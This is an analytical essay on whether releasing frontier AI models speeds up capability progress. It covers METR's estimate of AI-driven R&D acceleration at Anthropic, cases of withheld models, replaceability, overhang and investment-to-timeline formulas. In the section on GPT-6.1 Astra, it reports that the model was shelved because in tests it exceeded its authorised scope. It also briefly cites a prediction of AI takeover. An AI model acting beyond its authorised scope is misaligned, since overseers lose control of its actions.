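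Models released later, or in a week with more competing releases, got slightly fewer likes. If the paper's logarithms are natural ones, a 30-day delay is associated with about 3% fewer likes, and twice as many competitors in the same week with about 4.5% fewer. Later models may have fewer likes partly because they had fewer months to collect them before the count. The paper compares models with similar numbers of downloads, which should remove some of this problem.

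Likes measure popularity, and the study doesn't test whether early models were worse. Its theory comes from work by Hill and Stein in structural biology, a field with objective measures of quality. They found that scientists finished the most promising projects faster and at lower quality, because those projects attracted more competition. Their finding is better evidence that competition causes haste, but neither study covers frontier developers, which spend far more on each model and have much more to lose from a bad one.

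### The race to the top

Competition might also spread good practices. Dario Amodei has long defended Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he means setting an example and letting market-like pressure push other companies to follow it, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

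Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way.

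Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried for six years to balance the two, has made many mistakes, and has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is an unusually direct admission from the head of a frontier developer, although he does not estimate the size of the acceleration.

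Mowshowitz replies on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic is running two races, drawing competitors into better safety practices and into a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the first effect makes up for the second. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still lead by example when it is not ahead, though with somewhat less force.

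That footnote is important because it separates the benefit of influencing rivals from much of the downside of leading. Anthropic could give up the lead and keep most of its influence if an employer in second place can change its rivals' behaviour nearly as well as the leader can, but not if customers and recruits listen mainly to whoever has the best model.

At least one practice has recently spread between rivals. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent reviewers who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, OpenAI made the same commitment. Mowshowitz praises both companies for this but writes that neither has given the evaluators the full access it promised. The commitment concerned how Anthropic works and did not depend on any release, so it is unclear whether Anthropic needed to have the strongest model to set this example.

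## Whether capabilities advance when a model is withheld

A developer worried about these effects can finish a model and not sell it. The developer can still use the model to write code, run experiments and grade the output of later models, while customers and rivals go without. This is the argument against critics of releases, who often assume that withholding a model slows progress.

The acceleration caused by a release is the difference between when a capability arrives with the release and when it would arrive without it. If the developer uses the model internally either way, internal use brings both dates forward and mostly cancels out. The release then adds only the effects of customers, investors and rivals. Even if internal use speeds up progress much more than the release does, that isn't an argument against releasing.

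Withholding a model can even speed up research for a while, because the chips that would have served its customers can be used for experiments instead. The gain is small if those customers keep using an older model, which also needs chips.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on internal use is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR held about 15 interviews. According to Mowshowitz, it also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, code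 output, and spending on AI agents.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered the interviews and private data, and its overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

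METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Its guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Suppose progress runs at $R$ times the old rate and AI use is responsible for a share $q$ of the increase. AI use then multiplies the rate of progress by

$$m = \frac{R}{1 + (1 - q)(R - 1)}$$

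With $R = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, $m$ is about 1.7, so work that would take five months without AI takes three. Across METR's plausible range for $R$, $m$ runs from 1.2 to 2.1. The true range is wider because $q$ is also very uncertain.

Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. METR heard that fully autonomous work contributes less, but saw some signs that it will soon matter more. Anthropic could use the models in either way without selling them, but it was selling some of them, so we cannot attribute the whole speed-up to models that outsiders lacked.

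The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models: Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model on METR's chart and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that lead equals about three weeks of progress. If dprkay is right that each pair comes from the same pretraining run, Anthropic's researchers gained only a little from also having the unreleased version. Model 4 scored higher, and dprkay found no public model to pair it with.

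### How far to trust the estimate

Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Both figures can be roughly right. If AI makes 55% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher finishes all of it only twice as fast.

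METR had been sceptical of such surveys before. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers (summarised in *Featured Research*) found that the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR doubts the size of that effect too.

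The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that if lines of code are as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. AI tends to write long code, which would weaken the inference. Higher output per researcher also speeds up progress less if experiments still have to wait for chips.

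METR also has doubts about its main measure, AECI, because it covers well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

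Two things make me-too optimism an unlikely explanation for the result.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Its estimate was higher than the one in Anthropic's public risk report in August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that report's private version.

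METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts many of METR's conclusions and agrees that AI is speeding up the research, but thinks it is hard to say exactly how much.

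### What released models show

Progress at the public frontier sped up much less. The ECI record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI finds for the whole period since September 2024. METR's estimate also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Other choices in the analysis produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

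If one plots only Anthropic's public models, most of the acceleration could be a single jump with Claude Mythos. Anthropic's estimates from April depended heavily on the starting date. Growth had risen 1.86-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, the last major model before Mythos Preview. Todd found two explanations for the jump more plausible than a sudden tripling of researchers' productivity. It might have been a fluke, or Mythos might be a much larger model, as its roughly fivefold price suggests. A larger model brings some future gains forward, but a developer can't keep enlarging its models at that rate.

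The later unreleased models kept improving quickly, which makes a one-time jump less likely. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 times that Anthropic published with its small model Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9 times. But a jump followed by a milder acceleration is still possible. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. That slope is within METR's plausible range, and this reading seems at least as reasonable as a steady doubling of the rate of progress since October 2025.

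METR followed up on 20 November with a study of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Anthropic sold products throughout, so the study cannot show how fast the company would have progressed without customers. The closest evidence on that question comes from cases in which a developer withheld something. These cases are poor experiments because the developers chose what to withhold and everyone else kept working.

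### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic had a working Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT and held it back for roughly six months. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude on 14 March 2023 and said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

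OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. Google already had PaLM. Rivals were therefore building models of similar or greater strength without having seen Claude, so withholding it can have done little to delay them.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have postponed the commercial race. If the company had launched Claude in September 2022 and the public had reacted as it did to ChatGPT, Google's code red might have come about three months earlier. But Anthropic was little known, so its chatbot might have attracted far less attention. In 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that word of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI shortly before it decided to launch ChatGPT. If that rumour hurried OpenAI, Claude helped to start the race even though it had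 not been released.

### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026, gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, and made a model of this class generally available on 9 June as Claude Fable 5. Amodei says the company gave up part of a several-month lead by waiting.

The public scores are consistent with his claim. Epoch AI puts Fable 5 about six points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. At 14 points a year, that is about five months of progress. However, the two scores come from different editions of the index, and the models Anthropic had in February may have been weaker than Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and it scores about the same as Fable 5 in the edition that covers both, so by June Anthropic no longer had a measurable public lead on this index.

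Anthropic's waiting may still have affected OpenAI. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon to have been trained in response, so OpenAI had evidently been working on it already. But a general release of Mythos in February might have made OpenAI hurry, or add resources to its next model. Anthropic also published results for Mythos Preview in April, so rivals then knew what was possible and what they had to beat.

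The delay probably did more to hinder distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax began drawing on an earlier Claude model within a day of its release. A company that Anthropic had not chosen as a Mythos partner would have had to wait until June, steal access or find a partner willing to share it.

Research continued inside Anthropic during the delay, which fell within the period in which METR found faster progress. In the second quarter, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code as in earlier years. This does not prove that Mythos caused the speed-up. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released that spring, stayed close to the older trend, though Anthropic may have done most of the work on it before its researchers had made much use of Mythos.

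### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported in late September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI kept using its base model for further training.

A base model comes from pretraining alone, so OpenAI kept the most expensive part of its work and could try again with different post-training. OpenAI lost some post-training work and several weeks or months of sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but this was much less than it would have lost by abandoning the base model too.

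OpenAI's public models fell slightly behind Anthropic's for a time, because OpenAI had only the older GPT-6 Astra available to compete with the new Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra later closed most of the gap.

It is unclear from this sequence how much withholding GPT-6.1 slowed OpenAI's research. GPT-6.2 might have arrived sooner if selling GPT-6.1 had brought in money and user data, or later if serving customers had left fewer chips for research. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because it exceeded its instructions, which also made it risky to use on the company's own systems, so OpenAI may have gained less from it internally than Anthropic did from Mythos.

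### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence, but in their founding statement they promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

By April 2025 investors had put about $3 billion into Sutskever's company and valued it at $32 billion. So a founder with his reputation, at least, can raise large sums without a product. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

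Sutskever argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that such comparisons overstate the difference, because larger companies use much of their compute and staff to serve customers. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the difference is still large when spending on customers is excluded. The company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, about twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by April 2025.

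Safe Superintelligence had released no model by late 2025, so outsiders could not use benchmarks to judge whether it was close to the frontier. It is also a poor guide to what would happen if nobody sold AI, because its researchers can read other developers' publications and use their products, and ChatGPT's success had already made investors keen on AI when the company was raising money. Sutskever said in the same interview that the plan might change, partly because he saw value in people encountering powerful AI before it is finished.

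### Which routes withholding closes

Withholding has different effects on the routes by which a release can speed up progress:

| Route | What happens if a developer withholds one model |
|---|---|
| The developer's own research | Continues, sometimes with more chips |
| Sales | The model earns nothing, but older ones keep selling |
| Investment | Continues if investors trust the team or its other products |
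| Proof that a result is possible | Reaches rivals if the developer publishes scores or the news leaks |
| Distillation and research use by rivals | Stops, apart from theft and access through partners |
| Learning from users | Shrinks to what staff and partners provide |
| Pressure on rivals | Falls, but announcements and rumours can still cause haste |

Withholding a model does most to block the ways followers catch up. It slows a leader less if the leader has older products to sell and can use the new model in its own research. Mythos is the clearest case, since Anthropic's revenue grew very fast even while it kept the model from general sale. Withholding one model for four months is therefore likely to widen the gap between the internal and public frontiers without stopping progress at either.

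Withholding every new model for years would be different, because it would threaten the developer's funding. Anthropic now relies on customers to cover nearly all its costs, and many would leave if its products fell far behind. It would then have to persuade investors to pay for research at its current scale, and Safe Superintelligence had not come close to raising that much by 2025. Over a few months, though, a developer that wants to slow the internal frontier has to limit its own use of the model, for example by waiting before using it to improve later ones.

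## How large the speed-up is

Published estimates of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of one release, or one company, range from less than a week to about five months. Most are guesses from online discussions in 2023. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for a later release such as Claude Mythos or GPT-6 Astra. There are two general reasons to think the effect is small: a rival would soon have released something similar, and a later jump would partly make up for any progress held back now.

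### Whether a rival would have released it anyway

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have released an equivalent product anyway. A release adds little to the pace of progress if another developer has a similar model nearly ready and would launch it on about the same date whatever the first developer does, with much the same effect on customers, investors and rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released their best models within weeks of each other, so they now usually have similar models ready. Developers further behind are harder to assess because their ability to step in depends partly on the leaders' earlier work. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without American developers to follow. Releases explain only some of that difference, because Chinese developers also gain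 from published research, stolen secrets and gossip. But a Chinese developer that could replace an American product within seven months today might have needed considerably longer if American developers had released less.

The rival's launch date may also depend on what the first developer does. In 2023 a commenter on a forum post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that OpenAI had hardly any competitors at its level. Without Anthropic, the commenter thought, OpenAI could have waited longer before improving on ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In July 2025 Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that some rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. The two views are compatible, because a company may relax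 when it feels safely ahead and work harder when it sees a chance to win.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) similarly argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Research money then moves from one developer to another, and the field's total barely changes. But some of the money may not move, since customers can keep using an older model. ChinaTalk expects that revenue American developers lost by delaying releases would not necessarily go to Chinese developers.

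ChatGPT is the best evidence that two equally capable products can have very different effects. OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, a model for software developers, a few days earlier. Some people who used both thought they were about equally good, but only ChatGPT became famous. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In the comments, he attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its design as a conversational assistant, its ease of use, and the public's failure to notice earlier progress.

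His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Habryka thought RLHF had mattered much more. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, to its Bing search engine. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. He took this as evidence that a company without OpenAI's methods could not yet have sold an equivalent product. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

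Even a product that someone else would have released anyway usually has some effect, because it arrives sooner than its replacement would have. When a reader suggested that RLHF research made no difference if others would have done it anyway, Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of work in most of science and engineering.

The effects of individual releases also need not add up to the effect of all of them. Suppose that if either of two developers had not launched a product, the other would have launched a similar one within a month, but if neither had, customers would have waited a year for a third company. Each developer then sped things up by at most a month, though together they sped things up by a year. Separate effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. A commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of two founders, neither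 of whom would have started their company without the other. Each founder's contribution is then the full value of the company, so the two contributions add up to twice that value.

### Whether progress would catch up later

An overhang is unused potential, such as idle compute or known methods, that allows capability to jump later if progress is held back now. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then largely return to where it would have been without the restriction.

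This argument applies better to a limit on training than to a delayed release. A developer that withholds a product normally keeps its chips running, so idle compute doesn't build up. But a gap does grow between how good the models are and how good people think they are, and Christiano's version of the argument is about this gap. He wrote that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

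There was a lot of unused potential before ChatGPT. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* lists close to 100 million graphics chips a year, made mostly for video games, along with factories that could easily switch to new designs, vast amounts of digital text, and office work that people already did on computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. If ChatGPT had come out a year later, the build-up might have been even steeper.

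A similar jump would be harder in 2026 because chips are scarce. A developer that resumed after a long pause would have to compete for new chips, and building data centres and training models takes time whatever the budget. Better algorithms could still cause a jump, since developers short of compute have more reason to look for ways to use less.

Progress also rarely catches up completely after a delay. If progress slows by four weeks and later recovers three of them, it is still one week behind. In the meantime, people have up to four extra weeks, which are valuable if used well. Christiano thought extra time early on was worth relatively little, because most effective safety work needs systems that are close to being dangerous. He would rather see the first transformative AI come from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, because after a $1 billion run developers could still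 increase their spending tenfold very quickly.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly concludes that pausing and restarting before the critical period may not lengthen that period, and may even shorten it. The essay favours limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

One reader asked Christiano whether it would be better to agree not to rush when a pause ends. Such an agreement would remove much of the overhang problem, but it would require coordination that developers lacked in 2023 and were only beginning to discuss in 2026.

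Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with AIs potentially taking over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, the period in which he considered time most valuable has arrived, so his 2023 reason for treating a few weeks of acceleration as a minor harm no longer applies to new releases.

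Replaceability and overhang cannot both apply in full to the same release. If a rival immediately releases a comparable model, very little potential goes unused, so there is no later jump. Withholding a model leaves potential unused only if it slows someone down.

### The estimates for ChatGPT

The most detailed estimates of one release's effect come from the exchange between Christiano and Habryka, who had both already taken sides. Christiano was defending his own research, and Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI.

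Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Asked to justify this, he worked as follows:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 is between $200 billion and $500 billion.
2. It can vary by about 50% from year to year.
3. About half of that variation depends on which products take off, which makes $50 billion to $125 billion.
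4. ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of this amount.

He thought that was about right for the biggest AI product in years. Christiano had first called the $10 billion unreasonable, since GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's decisions and many other things must also have affected investment. But a reply in the thread pointed out that independent effects combine as squares. If yearly investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for 100 separate causes worth $10 billion each:

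$$100 \times (\$10\text{bn})^2 = (\$100\text{bn})^2$$

After seeing how broadly Habryka defined investment, Christiano said he would probably agree to an increase in investment of 2 to 5%. He guessed that this would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He put the total effect of the ChatGPT release at one to four weeks.

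Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the $10 billion to go directly towards AGI, and so to count three to five times as much as average AI spending. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. When Reuters reported that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. He didn't convert this into weeks, but scaling his earlier range by 50% would give 12 to 24 weeks.

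Christiano and Habryka both suspected that the effect on dates was not the most important one. Christiano thought that more people entering the field probably mattered more. Habryka worried that Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the existing AI developers and would make regulation harder. One person countered that large companies often support costly regulation because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

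In a footnote he added later, Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

### From a share of investment to weeks

Neither of them showed how he got from dollars to weeks, but a simple formula gives similar results. Suppose a capability arrives when the total ever invested in AI reaches a certain level, and that total grows exponentially at rate $g$. If a release makes the total larger by a fraction $x$, the capability arrives earlier by

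$$\Delta = \frac{\ln(1 + x)}{g}$$

If the total doubles every year, $g$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An increase of 2 to 5% then equals 1.5 to 3.7 weeks of growth, close to Christiano's range for the whole release. Habryka suggested multiplying the increase by three at the low end and five at the high end, which makes it 6 to 25%, or about 4 to 17 weeks of growth. That range includes his own estimate of 8 to 16 weeks.

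The assumed growth rate matters as much as the size of the increase:

| Total investment doubles every | 2% more | 5% more | 6% more | 25% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 12 months | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 24 months | 3.0 weeks | 7.3 weeks | 8.7 weeks | 33 weeks |

A given percentage buys less time when investment grows quickly, because ordinary growth would soon have supplied the same money.

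The formula also assumes that the increase lasts. When spending doubles every year, half of all the money ever spent was spent in the past year. Adding 2 to 5% to a single year's spending raises the total by only 1 to 2.5%, which puts progress 5 to 13 days ahead at the end of that year. The gain then halves every year, because the total keeps doubling while the extra amount stays the same. This is roughly consistent with Christiano's guess of less than a week.

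Replaceability shrinks the effect in a similar way. Suppose ChatGPT raised all later investment by a fraction $x$, but another product would have done the same after a delay $d$. ChatGPT then added only the extra money invested during that delay. At a time $t$ after the release, for small $x$, this brings capabilities forward by about

$$\Delta(t) \approx \frac{x\,(e^{gd} - 1)\,e^{-gt}}{g}$$

Christiano thought that if ChatGPT had not opened people's eyes, the release of GPT-4 104 days later probably would have. With yearly doubling and an $x$ of 5%, ChatGPT's head start was worth about three days after one year and less than one day after three years. With an $x$ of 25%, it was worth about two weeks after one year and less than four days after three years.

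On these assumptions, earlier investment alone cannot support an estimate of several months. For that estimate to hold, ChatGPT must have had some effect that GPT-4 would not have had a few months later. For example, it might have alarmed Google more because it was a surprise, or given Microsoft a reason to compete in search that it would otherwise have lacked. Habryka's allowance for a worse race covers such effects, but the formula omits them.

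### What the formula leaves out

The formula attributes all AI progress to investment. If investment causes only a share $w$ of progress and the rest would happen anyway, the speed-up is $w$ times the formula's result. For example, much of the historical fall in the price of compute came from general progress in chipmaking and from demand for video games. If such outside causes account for half of progress, an increase of 2 to 5% with yearly doubling brings progress forward by only 0.7 to 1.8 weeks.

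*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to put $w$ close to 1. In the paper's model, better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. The assumption about algorithms, which the paper acknowledges is contestable, rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without additional chips.

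In this model, a release that raises the growth rate of compute, and not just its level, saves more time the further away the milestone is. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a milestone six doublings away would arrive about five weeks earlier with 5% faster growth.

The formula also ignores the time it takes to turn money into compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete, and that uncertainty makes investors invest, deploy a product to see what it earns, and then decide whether to invest more. A release could therefore matter more than the smooth formula implies, because investors may wait to see the product before investing again. But they don't always wait. Anthropic raised its $65 billion in May 2026 before it put a Mythos-class model on general sale.

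Other omitted effects work in different directions. Serving customers uses chips that researchers could otherwise use, while rivals learn from the product and may change their plans. Releases also draw politicians' attention, which could eventually slow the field down.

### How the 2023 figures have held up

Habryka's total of $200 billion to $500 billion was a guess, and another commenter thought it much too high. The commenter calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when each company's total staff was only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies together would invest about $50 billion in AI in 2023. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be about 7% of the total, or about five weeks of growth at a rate of doubling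 every year.

Spending on frontier research was far smaller than any of these totals. If ChatGPT had led to $1 billion more for such research, that would have been 20% of what OpenAI is estimated to have spent on research compute in 2024. A lasting 20% increase gives a speed-up of about 14 weeks. This supports Habryka's view that money for frontier developers should count for more than average AI spending, but nobody has shown how much of the $10 billion he cites went to them.

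Investment has since grown at roughly the assumed rate. The four big technology companies planned a 77% rise for 2026, which is equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. AI computing capacity has grown much faster, doubling about every five months if it has increased a thousandfold since the start of 2022. If progress depends on the amount of compute rather than its cost, the six-month row of the table is more accurate, and a given percentage increase saves about half as much time.

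Because spending has grown, a permanent increase of 2 to 5% would also be larger in dollars than it was in 2023, amounting to between $15 billion and $36 billion in 2026 at those four companies alone. ChatGPT would still be adding this much only if no other product would have persuaded the companies to spend the money by now, which seems unlikely after four years of competing releases.

### Three to five months for one company

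A larger estimate appeared in the comments under Karnofsky (2023), *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. One plan he discusses is building a "successful, careful AI lab" that stays near the frontier. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed at the time a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

The commenter who thought OpenAI had few competitors objected that a company like Anthropic makes the race worse. The commenter's rough guess was that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months within nine months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. The commenter expected the effect to grow because AI speeds up AI research and earlier products attract investment and talent sooner.

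Karnofsky called it a big leap to conclude that releasing a product some months early brings transformative AI that much sooner. He argued that one should hold GPT-4's release date fixed when judging the effect of ChatGPT's. Research would have continued in the meantime, and the established developers already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would also have been just as impressive and profitable without ChatGPT before it.

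Part of the disagreement was about what attracts money. If investors and researchers enter the field a certain time after the first burst of excitement, then starting that excitement three months earlier brings them in nearly three months earlier. If they respond to how capable the best available product is, an earlier ChatGPT makes little difference once GPT-4 is out. Karnofsky thought the truth was somewhere in between. He added that politicians' attention might depend more on elapsed time than research does, in which case an earlier ChatGPT would also have brought regulation forward.

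On whether the effect compounds, Karnofsky has the better argument. Suppose the pace of progress depends only on the state $x$ that the field has reached, including its models, money and people:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x)$$

If a release puts the field today where it would otherwise have been in three months, every later milestone arrives three months early. This holds even if AI speeds up AI research, because that speed-up also begins just three months early. The gain is smaller if progress also depends on things the release doesn't speed up, such as building a chip factory. It can exceed three months only if the release changes how the field develops afterward, for example by bringing in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out.

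The release dates also probably moved less than the commenter supposed. OpenAI held the finished GPT-4 for seven months before launch, so a shorter wait could account for any change in the date. Karnofsky wrote that in mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration, but that the additional harm from another competitor seemed much lower once ChatGPT was out.

### What a formal model gives for slower development

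The AI Futures Project has a model that can estimate delays more systematically. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to assess the measures that Dario Amodei had announced or proposed the day before.

The model measures a developer's progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Software improves through research, which requires programming, chips for experiments, and good judgement about which experiments to run. As AI models get better, they take over more of the programming and then more of the judgement, so software improves faster and the next models are better still. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The project runs the model many times with different assumptions and reports the median result.

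Lifland considers two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is as good as the best people at AI research and automates the work fully. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. He gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks later | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using new models for capability research, throughout | about 2 weeks for the AI researcher, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
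| Waiting 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months for the AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

Postponing a single training run by six weeks delays progress by only 5 to 7% of that time, because the rest of the research continues. Software keeps improving in the meantime, so the run starts with better methods, and the developer can use the chips for other work. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of this delay is slightly too low. Investors did not seem to see the six weeks as a serious setback either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain much of the rise.

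A waiting period costs more because it recurs with every new model. A much simpler equation than the AI Futures Project's shows why. Let $x$ be the ability of the best model, and suppose it improves in proportion to the ability of the model that researchers were allowed to use, which is older by the waiting period $\tau$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x(t - \tau)$$

If $\tau$ is short, reaching a level $F$ times as high takes about $\tau \ln F$ longer than it would without the wait. A 14-day wait therefore delays a 2.7-fold improvement by about two weeks and a 7.4-fold one by about four weeks. In Lifland's figures, the more distant milestone is likewise delayed by about twice as much as the nearer one.

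His estimates for the waiting periods are generous. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day period covers every small improvement to a model. In practice, a developer might wait only before using major new models, and the improvements in between would keep research moving.

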